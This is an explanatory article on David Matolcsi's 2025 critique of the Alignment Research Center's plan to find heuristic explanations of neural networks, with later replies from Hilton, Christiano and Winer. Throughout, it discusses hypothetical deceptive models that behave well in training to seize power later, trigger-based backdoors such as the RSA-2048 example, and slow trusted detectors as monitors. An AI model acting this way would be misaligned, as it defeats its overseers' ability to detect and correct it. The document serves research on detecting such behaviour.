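# David Matolcsi's 2025 critique of the Alignment Research Center's search for heuristic explanations

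## The author, ARC's plan and the assumption behind it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano in 2021, is a nonprofit research organisation that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Its theoretical work aims to find formal explanations of why trained neural networks behave as they do, in a mathematical language that an algorithm can use and no person needs to read. ARC calls these heuristic explanations, or heuristic arguments. The danger it focuses on most is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because this serves other goals that it has. Behavioural tests cannot expose such a model, but an explanation of why it behaves well might.

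In spring 2025 David Matolcsi, who had recently left ARC, published "Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations" on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that anyone could produce explanations good enough for ARC's plan.

### Matolcsi and his three posts

Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025. *Low probability estimation in language models*, an ARC write-up of experiments, credits him with theoretical contributions. When he published the critique, he was at the European AI Office and wrote in a personal capacity. ARC is separate from METR, the evaluation group that began at ARC as ARC Evals, and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark.

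Matolcsi wrote the posts because many of the questions ARC was working on had never appeared in print, and even people applying for jobs there knew little about them. He had volunteered to fix this soon after joining, but kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who understood it most fully. Once he had quit, he saw no reason to wait. He warned that the posts probably misrepresent some of what Christiano and Xu believe, so where he says that ARC has no solution, ARC may have had one that he did not understand.

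ARC supported Matolcsi in writing the sequence, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, although much of it is negative, and later recommended it on the ARC site to readers who want to understand the objections to ARC's plans. The sequence has two further parts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) examines whether an explanation of a model's normal behaviour could be used to distinguish treachery from behaviour that is new but harmless. *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) examines whether explanations could be used to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that is too rare to appear in tests.

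Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about 0%, and said that people at ARC usually gave it 10 to 20%. He was nervous about stating his figure, which reflects a decision as much as a forecast: with stakes this high, he explained, any larger number would oblige him to go back and work at ARC. He likened this to Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a minute chance of an enormous payoff dictates what a person does. He thought some parts of the plan might be impossible in theory, but mostly he found it hugely ambitious and hardly begun. He compared it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another paved the road in New York. Christiano left ARC in 2024 and returned in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman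 AI makes its researchers redundant.

Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that ARC's work would produce a practical technique as a byproduct, as earlier research on network internals had produced sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into more readable features. He was most hopeful about new ways of spotting anomalies, as one safety method among several. He also thought ARC deserved credit for having a plan, when most researchers who study network internals have no specific route from their results to safe AI.

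### From an explanation to a warning

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. ARC would begin by defining a second loss that measures how well a candidate explanation, π, accounts for what the network does. As the developer trains the network, an automated search would train π to reduce this second loss.

ARC wants the two to grow together because a network may be harder to explain once training is finished. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post from late 2022, treats training as a long series of small changes. Suppose that π is a good explanation at one step and that the next step changes the network slightly. If π needs a repair no larger than that change, finding the repair should take about as much work as finding the change did. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC points out that most cryptographers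 believe programs can be scrambled so perfectly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than its inputs and outputs already reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, inspecting them after training would be hopeless, so ARC wants to record each structure as it forms during training.

All this takes extra computing power, called the alignment tax, which ARC measures as a percentage of the computing power used in training. Developers will accept the tax only if it is small. One of Matolcsi's main objections concerns how to use this limited amount of computing power.

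If the search finds π, nobody will be able to read it, so its value will depend on what a program can do with it. ARC had two uses in mind.

The first, Mechanistic Anomaly Detection (MAD), flags cases in which a model gets its usual result for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the standard example, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. In a set of carefully checked examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, and the explanation π is that light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaches the lens. Later the AI takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a false image, so the pictures stay the same but π no longer accounts for them. A detector that compares the model's internal activity with π would detect the mismatch and raise an alarm.

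Deceptive alignment should leave a similar trace. A model that answers honestly in training, then lies in deployment when lying benefits it, produces its answers in different ways. Matolcsi was not convinced, because a schemer that betrays its developers may be acting for exactly its usual reason: its good behaviour also served its pursuit of power. Defining the usual reason more narrowly would catch the schemer but would also set off false alarms. If a robber attacks with nanobots and the AI honestly fights them off with its own, the diamond stays in the vault for a reason that appeared in no training example. He suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might be enough to set off a false alarm. ARC conceded in a 2026 update that nobody has yet turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly set MAD aside while it works on why models perform well at all.

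The other use, Low Probability Estimation (LPE), is easier to define. Take a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a program C that returns 1 when an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D, even when that probability is too small for ordinary testing to detect. A tester who has enough computing power for 10,000 runs and sees no catastrophe cannot tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in a trillion. Such small risks matter because an event that is extremely rare among today's inputs can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the case that worries ARC, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

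The program C is a catastrophe detector. ARC assumed that C is reliable but too slow for everyday use, for instance because it is a weaker but trusted model that reasons at great length about each action. If C were also as fast as the model it checks, a developer could filter every action through it, and assuming that it exists would assume the problem away. ARC thought that somebody might build such a slow detector, but mainly made the assumption as an intermediate step and hoped to drop it later.

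Knowing a network's structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with probability 10⁻⁶. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, and plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it once. Someone who has learned from the network's structure which three conditions matter can count each one separately. In 3 million random inputs, each condition turns up about three times, and multiplying the three frequencies gives an estimate of roughly the right size.

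Multiplying the probabilities of several properties gives the probability of seeing them together only if the properties are independent. In Matolcsi's example, an AI acts catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. Multiplying gives (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But if the three properties always occur together, the true figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the prompts that people write, so studying the network alone may not reveal it.

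ARC could also use the estimate as a training signal, adjusting the model until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. Matolcsi liked a simpler version of this idea and thought experiments on it could be fairly useful. He challenged the ambitious version with an old example of Christiano's, in which a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Any distribution that testers can write down gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be astronomically small, and training against such a weak signal would barely change the model's plan. ARC accepted the point and expected to need a more sophisticated method.

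### Arguments that fall short of proof

Heuristic arguments are older than ARC, and mathematicians often rely on them. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There is no known proof that there are infinitely many of them, but mathematicians generally believe there are because of a short heuristic calculation.

Around a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up from 2 to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is almost a quarter too low.

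The presumption of independence was too crude. If n is odd then n + 2 is odd as well, but the calculation treated these as independent events. Correcting this doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it, because independence puts the chance that 3 divides neither number at 4/9, when it is really 1/3, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and larger primes have ever smaller effects. Together the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,248 pairs, within 1% of the true count.

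A hidden pattern could still stop twin primes from appearing beyond a certain point. People making this kind of argument assume independence unless someone has offered a reason against it, and they revise their answer when someone does.

ARC wanted a program that reasons like this automatically. In ARC's 2025 notation, an estimator G takes a quantity X and an explanation π and returns an estimate of X, written G(X|π). If X is the number of twin primes below one million and π contains only the density of the primes, G(X|π) should be about 6,247. If π also contains the facts about divisibility, the estimate should be about 8,248. For a neural network, X might be its average loss on some task, or the probability that C returns 1.

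A true argument can make such an estimator's answer worse, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever else anyone adds. If the estimator receives only the argument about even numbers, its answer jumps to about 12,494, further from the truth than the crude figure it started with. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC lists this as the problem of cherry-picking and says that the way a search finds its explanations must not bias the resulting estimates.

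### The no-coincidence principle

A short argument gives the right answer for twin primes. ARC's agenda needs something like this to be true in general. The conjecture that it is true is called the no-coincidence principle, after a phrase of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. It holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement of the fact. A network is a mathematical object, so "this network almost never produces a catastrophic output" is a mathematical statement. If some such statements were true for no reason, or for reasons vastly longer than the network, a search for π could fail however well ARC designed it.

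ARC illustrates the principle with random reversible circuits, which are chains of simple operations that shuffle strings of N bits without losing information. If a random circuit acts like a random shuffle of the 2ᴺ possible strings, the chance that it returns every input unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or about 1 in 20 trillion for strings of only four bits. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes the first. Eric Neyman states a related idea precisely in his ARC post "A computational no-coincidence principle" (2025). He conjectures that whenever a reversible circuit has a certain property that a random circuit would almost surely lack, some short piece of advice lets a fast program tell it apart from nearly all random circuits.

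The principle allows a heuristic argument to be wrong, as the crude count of twin primes was, provided a better one exists that explains why it failed.

Matolcsi found this dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He was more troubled by the words "in the right formal language", because no such language exists. Mathematicians have formal languages for writing proofs that computers can check. Nobody has built the equivalent for heuristic arguments, though people have used them for a very long time, and he thought that building it would be a revolution in mathematics. He judged that ARC's main attempt, the 2022 paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence", had not got far, and ARC had since given the project lower priority to work on neural networks directly. As of 2026, by its own account, ARC still has no good way of encoding structure and does not fully understand a single non-trivial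 example of the problem.

Without a language for writing explanations, nobody can measure their length, which makes test cases hard to judge. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the team looked for short heuristic arguments for famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found one. He was unsure about two results. The Basel problem asks for the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is π²/6. Jacobi's four-square theorem says that the number of ways to write n as a sum of four squares is eight times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. For n = 5 this gives 8 × (1 + 5) = 48. Both statements fit on a line, but he was not convinced that the simplest reasons for them are as simple as the statements.

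He worried more about the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, and nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true.

The method that works for twin primes gives the wrong answer for Hadamard matrices. A grid of size 1,024 has 523,776 pairs of rows, and two random rows of that length agree in exactly half of their places about 2.5% of the time. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be around 2 to the power of minus 1.7 million, and allowing for parity, as with the primes, still leaves the estimate far too low. Such matrices do exist, because four copies of a smaller Hadamard matrix, arranged in a square with every sign in one copy flipped, form a Hadamard matrix of twice the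 size. Ten doublings lead from a single +1 to size 1,024. This is the kind of short explanation that the principle demands, but it only covers powers of two, and the ARC team found none for multiples of 4 in general. As Matolcsi put it, that left ARC committed to believing that the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason that everyone has missed. He thought this an awkward foundation for a research programme in AI safety.

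*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, or people working closely with them, have since solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The two conjectures that matter here still appear to be open, though there has been partial progress on twin primes. Mathematicians had known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. By early September 2026, the statistician Weijie Su had lowered that bound to 186 using an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still very distant, because the methods behind these records run into a structural barrier before they reach a gap of 2.

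For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest multiple of 4 for which nobody had built a Hadamard matrix of that size, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* included it in a list of open problems whose solutions a computer can check. Building one would not settle the conjecture that Hadamard matrices exist at every multiple of 4. It would not help ARC much either, because ARC needs a reason why they exist at all of these sizes. Even a full proof might not supply one if it ran to hundreds of pages and contained no short idea. A disproof would suit ARC quite well, since there would be nothing left to explain.

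Christiano defends the principle from the historical record. He gives examples of computational experiments, such as simulating billiard balls on a table, trying a simple search algorithm on random logic puzzles, or counting how many random numbers are prime. The results often surprise people who tried to predict them by reasoning about the mechanism. But "in essentially every case", Christiano writes, people have eventually understood what was happening well enough for the reasoning and the experiment to agree approximately. Physicists keep working on an unexplained phenomenon until it makes sense. Machine learning is the main exception. GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate, and nobody can predict that rate by analysing the network. Christiano bets that networks differ from billiard balls only in being far more complicated.

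The long record Christiano appeals to is good evidence against the idea that computations are full of brute coincidences, but weaker evidence that explanations are short. "Eventually" can mean a century, and an explanation that took a century to find may be much bigger than the thing it explains, whereas ARC needs a π of about the same size as the network. Christiano himself thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena. A single stubborn case like Hadamard's is compatible with a claim about "essentially every" case, but it is evidence against a principle that covers "every" case.

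Matolcsi was willing to grant that mathematical facts might all have short explanations. He was more daunted by the things a network simply picks up from the world, for which there may be nothing inside the network to explain.

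## Facts that a network learned from the world

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason could be traced back through the 2008 election and the politics behind it, and eventually through the whole history of the world, but the network contains none of that history. It only learned a pattern that was common in its training text. Matolcsi called this pattern an empirical regularity, and thought an explanation of GPT-2 should accept it as a brute fact.

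If some facts can go unexplained, it is hard to say which ones must be explained. Someone could claim that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, and that this is also just a pattern from the training data that needs no explanation. A deceptive model would then escape notice. Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" is clearly harmless, but good behaviour in general is complex enough to hide deception. Matolcsi did not know where to draw the line between these cases. ARC hoped to avoid drawing one by using a loss function to determine what was worth explaining, which leads to the separate problem of capacity allocation.

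Matolcsi's biggest fear about the search for explanations concerned empirical regularities, the facts that a network learned from the world. He had noticed that ARC's hardest discussions tended to end with a promise to come back once the team could deal with these regularities. He began to think that how to deal with them was the central question of the agenda, that the team was avoiding it because they didn't know how to approach it, and that the project would most likely fail because of it.

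### Hilton's smaller goal

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, replied under the post in 2025. He thought Matolcsi had described the plan and the objections well, and counted "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that worried him most. But Hilton was hoping for something smaller than the full plan, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that was developed well enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete account of a network's internals would be. He saw MAD and LPE mainly as a proof of concept that ARC could revise later.

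Matolcsi agreed that the framework would be exciting, but he did not think it avoided the problem of empirical regularities, because a framework that applies to any network has to apply to networks that learned from real data. He strongly suspected that a similar problem would come up even in a method for a varied set of networks doing simple algorithmic tasks, which ARC had chosen largely to keep empirical regularities out. Explaining such networks one by one might avoid it, but he was not very excited about doing that. He asked Hilton for an example of a goal that deserved to be called a formal framework, had many potential applications and did not depend on solving the problem of empirical regularities.

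After discussing it with others, Hilton suggested one possible way around the problem, though he did not find it compelling. ARC could estimate the probability of a rare event when both the inputs and the event have exact mathematical definitions. The model would still have learned from real data, so ARC would have to limit its explanation to the parts of the model that matter for the formal event, rather than explain everything that lowers its loss. Those parts might still include empirical regularities, and estimates limited to formal events would be much less useful. Hilton conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model realistic enough to pose an alignment problem will have learned from real data.

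He still disagreed about the order of work. Empirical regularities did not seem harder to him than heuristic explanations, and he expected them to become a much more concrete problem once ARC had a working notion of an explanation. He now thought that both deserved some effort in parallel. Hilton's order makes some sense, since it is hard to say what an explanation may assume before anyone can say what an explanation is. It is also risky, because a framework that ARC develops in settings without empirical regularities may not work in settings that have them.

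### Making the whole question formal

Another commenter asked whether ARC could make the whole question formal. In this setup, a generator network turns random numbers into realistic inputs, the AI under study acts on them, and a detector flags catastrophic actions. How often the detector flags an action then depends only on three fixed programs and a source of random numbers. This makes the question purely mathematical, so in principle it has a full explanation.

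Matolcsi saw the appeal but doubted that it would help much. An AI that searches the web or talks to people does not fit inside a formal system. ARC also needs to start explaining during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. There it would explain the model's low loss on real text, and he could not see what formal statement would replace that. The generator itself would also have learned from real data. A search for the best explanation of the whole chain might be mostly wasted on why the generator writes what it writes, which the AI under study never had to learn.

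The commenter accepted most of this but thought that the compute needed to explain the generator was not a separate objection. If explaining a network adds only a little to the compute needed to train it, the same is true of the generator, which the developer had to train anyway. Both agreed that ARC would still have to explain a network that learned to predict the real world. Matolcsi wrote that the formal version "just passes the buck". The network to be explained is now the generator, and no one can find a reason in it for "Obama" to follow "Barack".

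### Tools, people and goals

Some of an AI's behaviour depends on things outside it. An AI that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. If it uses Google, its success depends on what is on the internet, and if it asks people for help, its success depends on human nature. No analysis of the AI's weights can cover all of this. ARC had concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about the outside world as the model does.

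Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's other aim of explaining the AI's real success rate. If the explanation may use only what the model knows, it seems to explain why the model expects to succeed. The expected and real success rates differ when the model is mistaken. For example, an AI that relies on a faulty calculator will fail more often than anything it knows would suggest. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC agreed that it wanted to explain what really happens. He also doubted that a model necessarily has any beliefs about why it acts as it does.

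Matolcsi saw a closely related difficulty with what he called teleological explanations, which explain an event by somebody's goal. Shoppers expect to find food on the shelves in the morning because the store employs competent people whose job is to put it there, and they do not need to know where the food comes from or how it travels. He thought that there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, and that an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond will therefore have to contain some teleological steps.

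An explanation is useless if it says only that "a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond", because that is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that has taken it and faked the picture. The same problem arises if the AI builds a second AI or hires people to help, and the explanation says only that they pursue the goals it gave them. Matolcsi could not tell how far an explanation should be allowed to rely on such statements. He expected ARC to answer that the explanation need contain only as much knowledge as the AI has, but he did not know how to turn that into a procedure.

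### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied under Matolcsi's post in summer 2026, more than a year after it appeared. He was back at ARC by then; his website listed his new position by 22 July, and *Returning to ARC* was public by 4 August. He thought ARC's answers had become bolder and easier to prove wrong, which he saw as good news because ARC would either succeed or fail sooner.

Matolcsi's main change was to allow far fewer brute facts. He says that in 2025 ARC expected to leave even some logical facts unexplained, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano agreed that this had been scary. If an explanation can assume the value of a queen, there is no obvious reason it cannot also assume that the model tells the truth.

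ARC now intends to explain everything about systems that consist only of computation, such as a chess network playing a particular program, where the rules and both players are code. Christiano's example is a model that becomes 96.2% less likely to win if it loses its queen. ARC aims to deduce figures like this from the structure of the computation, more accurately than by playing a batch of games, but it has not reached that target. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the deduction would also require an explanation of the opponent. He expects explaining a chess network to be about as hard as explaining a language model, although chess avoids some of the trouble with unknown inputs.

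When the data come from a source that nobody can write down, ARC would still have to learn facts about the data from observation. It would take those facts as given and deduce the network's behaviour from them.

In Matolcsi's example, an explanation has to derive from GPT-2's weights that the model outputs "Obama" after "Barack", but it may assume that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in real text, since that is due to events in the world. Together, these two facts explain why GPT-2 is right. The same distinction applies to good behaviour. Polite answers may simply follow polite requests in the training data, but this does not make the model polite on inputs it has never seen. ARC would have to derive the model's politeness from what the model computes. If the model is polite because it wants to stay in use until it can seize power, the derivation should have to include that motive.

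An explanation might still assume the model's good behaviour by presenting it as a fact about the data. Christiano answers that ARC will prefer simpler facts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), so picking out one pair of them takes about 31 bits. The statement "The model M always behaves nicely when asked" is about M, which makes it about as complicated as M, and the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. Presenting that statement as a fact about the data would require supposing that the world draws inputs at random and discards every input on which M would misbehave. That could be true, but Christiano thinks that no Bayesian or machine learning system would ever adopt this hypothesis.

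Some data, such as numbers paired completely at random, can only be described by listing them. A network that had only memorised such a list would leave almost nothing to derive. But a model has to do some interesting internal work before it can be misaligned, and Christiano expects ARC to be able to separate the model's machinery for planning, memory and inference from a much smaller set of facts about the data.

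This is a good answer to the objection as Matolcsi put it, because it gives a reason why "Obama" and good behaviour should be treated differently. In 2025, ARC could only hope that a loss function would separate them. Christiano also points out that if ARC fails to explain a network in a purely computational setting, it cannot blame an empirical regularity. But ARC now has to explain much more than before, and Matolcsi's main complaint was already that the agenda was too ambitious. Christiano admits that explaining more makes the whole agenda look a lot more ambitious, though he thinks it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps and makes the later ones more plausible.

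Christiano says that when a model uses outside tools, ARC wants to explain its real success rate, so the explanation will include facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into the calculator gives an accurate result. ARC would learn these facts with the same flexible methods used elsewhere in machine learning, and would score them by how well they predict various intermediate quantities. The standard for this picture of the environment is then that ARC knows "as much as the model knows". Because an AI learns by reducing its loss, Christiano thinks that if ARC learns everything about the environment needed to predict the loss, it will know at least everything the AI could have learned.

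This clears up the confusion over what ARC is explaining, but the last step is only an expectation. Matolcsi had mentioned an AI that waits for a signal that a coup would work. The risk depends on how often that signal will appear in deployment, which the AI may be able to estimate well. That knowledge might barely affect its training loss, so a description of the environment good enough to predict the loss could leave it out.

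Christiano had less to offer on explanations by goals. He agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, people will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and added that the first AI will be uncertain too. ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will succeed at aligning its successors or at anything else. It would help AI researchers the same way it tries to help human ones, by finding good alignment techniques for them to use. The agenda is meant to show how to align current types of systems, and it does not guarantee that every later system will be aligned.

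According to *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026), Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution. Those systems would then do much of the work of aligning their successors, the task for which ARC's method is least promising.

Christiano gives a fuller answer about the goals of the model under study in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. ARC's method would estimate a lower chance of winning for a chess network in games where it is not trying to win, because the explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. The method would never output the fact that the network is not trying. Similarly, a user could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and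 the estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over. The explanation therefore never has to stop at citing a goal. Christiano admits that this fails if the model takes over so well that an investigation would find nothing, as with the faked diamond.

### Why samples of the world may be safe

Learning about the environment from data seems to break ARC's rule that a mechanistic estimate must never assume untested inputs will turn out like tested ones. But nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or for relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests.

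Mike Winer addresses this in ARC's 2026 overview of its research, speaking for himself rather than the organisation. He argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in this way. ARC therefore has to analyse the model's internals, but it can learn about the source of the data from samples.

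In his simplest example, the inputs x follow a one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, with a known variance and an unknown mean. The task is to estimate the average of f(x), where f is the model, from T samples. Sampling runs all T inputs through f and averages the results. Winer would use the inputs only to estimate the mean of the bell curve, then work out the average of f over that curve from the structure of f. Both methods have an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but Winer's is smaller by a constant factor.

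The factor can be large when the event is rare. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and f is 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The true average of f is 0.00135. A thousand samples will contain one or two inputs above 3 on average, and the typical error of the sampling estimate is about 86% of the true value. The same samples determine the mean to within about 0.03, and calculating the tail of the curve from that estimated mean gives a typical error of about 10%.

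All of the gain comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If large values are actually more common than the curve implies, the second estimate will be too low, and a thousand samples may not reveal the error. Winer says that ARC probably needs some prior assumption about the inputs, and suggests richer ones, such as the output of an image-style generator network with random parameters. The example leaves open the much harder question of whether any of these assumptions fits what people type into a chatbot well enough to estimate a one-in-a-billion risk.

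Winer exempts deliberately poisoned data from his claim about nature, but there are other exceptions. A deployed AI deals with people who may want to trick it, and with other AIs that have been through the same kind of optimisation. If ARC learns from samples how a second AI behaves and treats this as a fact about the environment, it trusts that AI in the way it refuses to trust the first. Christiano's intermediate quantities need care for a similar reason. If any of them arise inside the model, learning them from samples comes close to assuming that the model will keep behaving as it has so far.

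### Left for a second phase

Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data, but that in a few months it went from having no idea how to approach the problem to having a list of bounded technical questions that nobody had got round to. Christiano calls observable phenomena "phase 2" of the project. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says that ARC's most ambitious goals separately require its methods to work on models that learned from real data. His 10% chance of reaching those goals therefore already accounts for the possibility that the methods won't work on such models.

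He also accepts that part of the old problem will come back. Nobody can describe the real world formally, so ARC will have to use hypotheses that a machine has learned, and it will matter how those hypotheses hold up in new situations. ARC hopes to keep these hypotheses separate from its analysis of the model, so that a scheming model can't influence what ARC believes about the world. Defining the presence of the diamond is harder still. Christiano would like to define it as whatever causes a certain pattern in the observations, and he has some ideas about why that should work, but he calls them far from a complete story.

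Christiano denies that this just moves the difficulty elsewhere. He thinks ARC is working on the hard part, and that if its approach fails on real data, it will probably also have failed in a well-defined environment such as a Python interpreter. He says ARC could test the separation between facts about the data and the workings of the model fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it cannot yet do even for the simplest networks. Hilton defended much the same sequence of work in 2025, but Christiano explains more clearly what the later step involves.

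Matolcsi did not say whether any of this changed his mind. He thanked Christiano for the update and wrote that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it constructively.

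## Deciding which behaviour to explain

In early 2025, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a fixed line between behaviour that needs an explanation and behaviour that does not. The loss that scored an explanation would also measure how much each part of the network's behaviour mattered. The search for π would then build the explanation piece by piece, starting with the pieces that were easiest to find and most important according to the loss. The search would have a fixed amount of computing power, and capacity allocation is the problem of using it on the right things. A search that explained a model's grammar, arithmetic and French history, but ran out of compute before it reached the model's honesty, would be useless for safety.

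To make this work, ARC needed a formal language in which simple regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack", worked like axioms, so that explaining them would gain nothing. By contrast, the claim that the AI behaves nicely in tests that ask it to would have to break down easily into smaller claims. For a deceptive model, these might be that the AI wants power and that pretending to be nice in tests is a good way to get it. Breaking the claim down would improve the explanation's score, so the search would find the deception early. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for building such a language and doubted that it was possible.

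### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An explanation of the model's behaviour has to include both facts. By most ordinary standards, the explanation would be better if it derived both from gravity, because one law would then account for them and for many other facts.

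A loss that rewards this kind of unification would push the search to rederive Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Matolcsi thought this would be catastrophic for the plan. The compute used in training limits how much a model can have learned, but explaining things the model never understood could take arbitrarily more compute than training did. The search could run out of compute while working on physics, before it reached any deception.

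ARC could try to explain only the model's own thinking and leave out its picture of the world, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two. The picture of the world can also matter for safety, for example when ARC needs to know the probability the model assigns to a signal for a coup appearing in deployment. The model's thinking also contains many mysteries. People often do things for reasons they don't know, and Matolcsi expected AI psychology to be similar. The search could waste resources on explaining these mysteries as easily as on explaining gravity.

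Another option is to explain only as much as the model itself understands, which would rule out Newton. Matolcsi thought ARC would probably have to do something like this, but he worried that it relied on naively treating the AI as a person. ARC was then studying a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list, and it makes no sense to ask what such a network understands. The rule could also leave out the motive ARC is looking for, since a model might pursue power without representing to itself that it does so.

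### A slow detector as a guide

ARC also considered working backwards from the catastrophe. ARC would join the untrusted model, U, to the slow but reliable catastrophe detector, C, treat them as a single model, and ask why the combined model almost never outputs "yes, this action is catastrophic". Tracing the answer back through C should lead to the parts of U that matter for catastrophes, and the search could concentrate on those parts.

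The problem is only worth solving if C is slow, since a developer with a fast detector could use it to filter U's actions. ARC imagined C as a weaker, trusted model, T, that thinks for a long time about each action. But it was unclear how far extra thinking time could make up for a weaker model, and Matolcsi asked how anyone could be sure that T would stay trustworthy while many copies of it debated at length.

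Most of ARC's theoretical work during Matolcsi's last six months there assumed a detector like this, but he knew of no actual method for the tracing. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he examines a simple case called safe distillation, in which T works out the right answer slowly and developers train U to reach the same answer much faster. ARC wants an alarm that goes off whenever U's answer differs from the one T would have given, and that doesn't require running T. This could be possible in principle because U has learned to solve the same problems, so T's answer should be somewhere inside U even when U outputs a different one. ARC vaguely hoped to find it by matching parts of U's computation with parts of T's that play the same role.

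Matolcsi thought this was clearly infeasible in the worst case. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is minimax, an algorithm that follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The two often choose the same move, but minimax takes exponential time, and Matolcsi could not imagine which of U's activations would correspond to which parts of minimax. He was similarly pessimistic about a more realistic pair, in which T writes out a long chain of reasoning and U answers in a single pass.

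If T and U can also search the web or consult people, they agree partly because of what they learn that way, which is an empirical regularity. ARC had hoped to use the detector to decide which facts it could safely leave unexplained. Explaining the detector's verdicts requires making the same decision, so Matolcsi feared that the idea was circular.

### Starting in pre-training

A detector evaluates actions, but the search for the explanation π would have to start before the model is trained for any particular task. Matolcsi thought that developers probably still spent most of their training compute on pre-training, and at that stage ARC can explain only why the model predicts text well. ARC's answer was to make this explanation general enough that it could easily become an explanation of something specific during later training, such as why the diamond appears safe on camera.

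Matolcsi granted that the search could, in theory, explain a pre-trained model's general abilities first and adapt the explanation to a particular task later. A limited amount of further training can adapt the model in this way, and the explanation might be just as easy to adapt. He still found the prospect very daunting. Explaining general abilities first also makes it harder to allocate capacity, because the search has to divide it up before anyone knows which abilities will matter.

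There is also a practical risk that ARC finishes its method, takes it to a lab, and learns that the lab no longer trains models from scratch and is still building on a base model from 2024. ARC would then have missed the stage in which much of the model's structure formed. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC accepted that this could be fatal to its plans and that it might have to ask the lab to train a new model. The risk remains in the newer version of the plan. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Winer still considers it necessary to monitor training, because the structure might be too well hidden in a finished network.

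### Copying gradient descent

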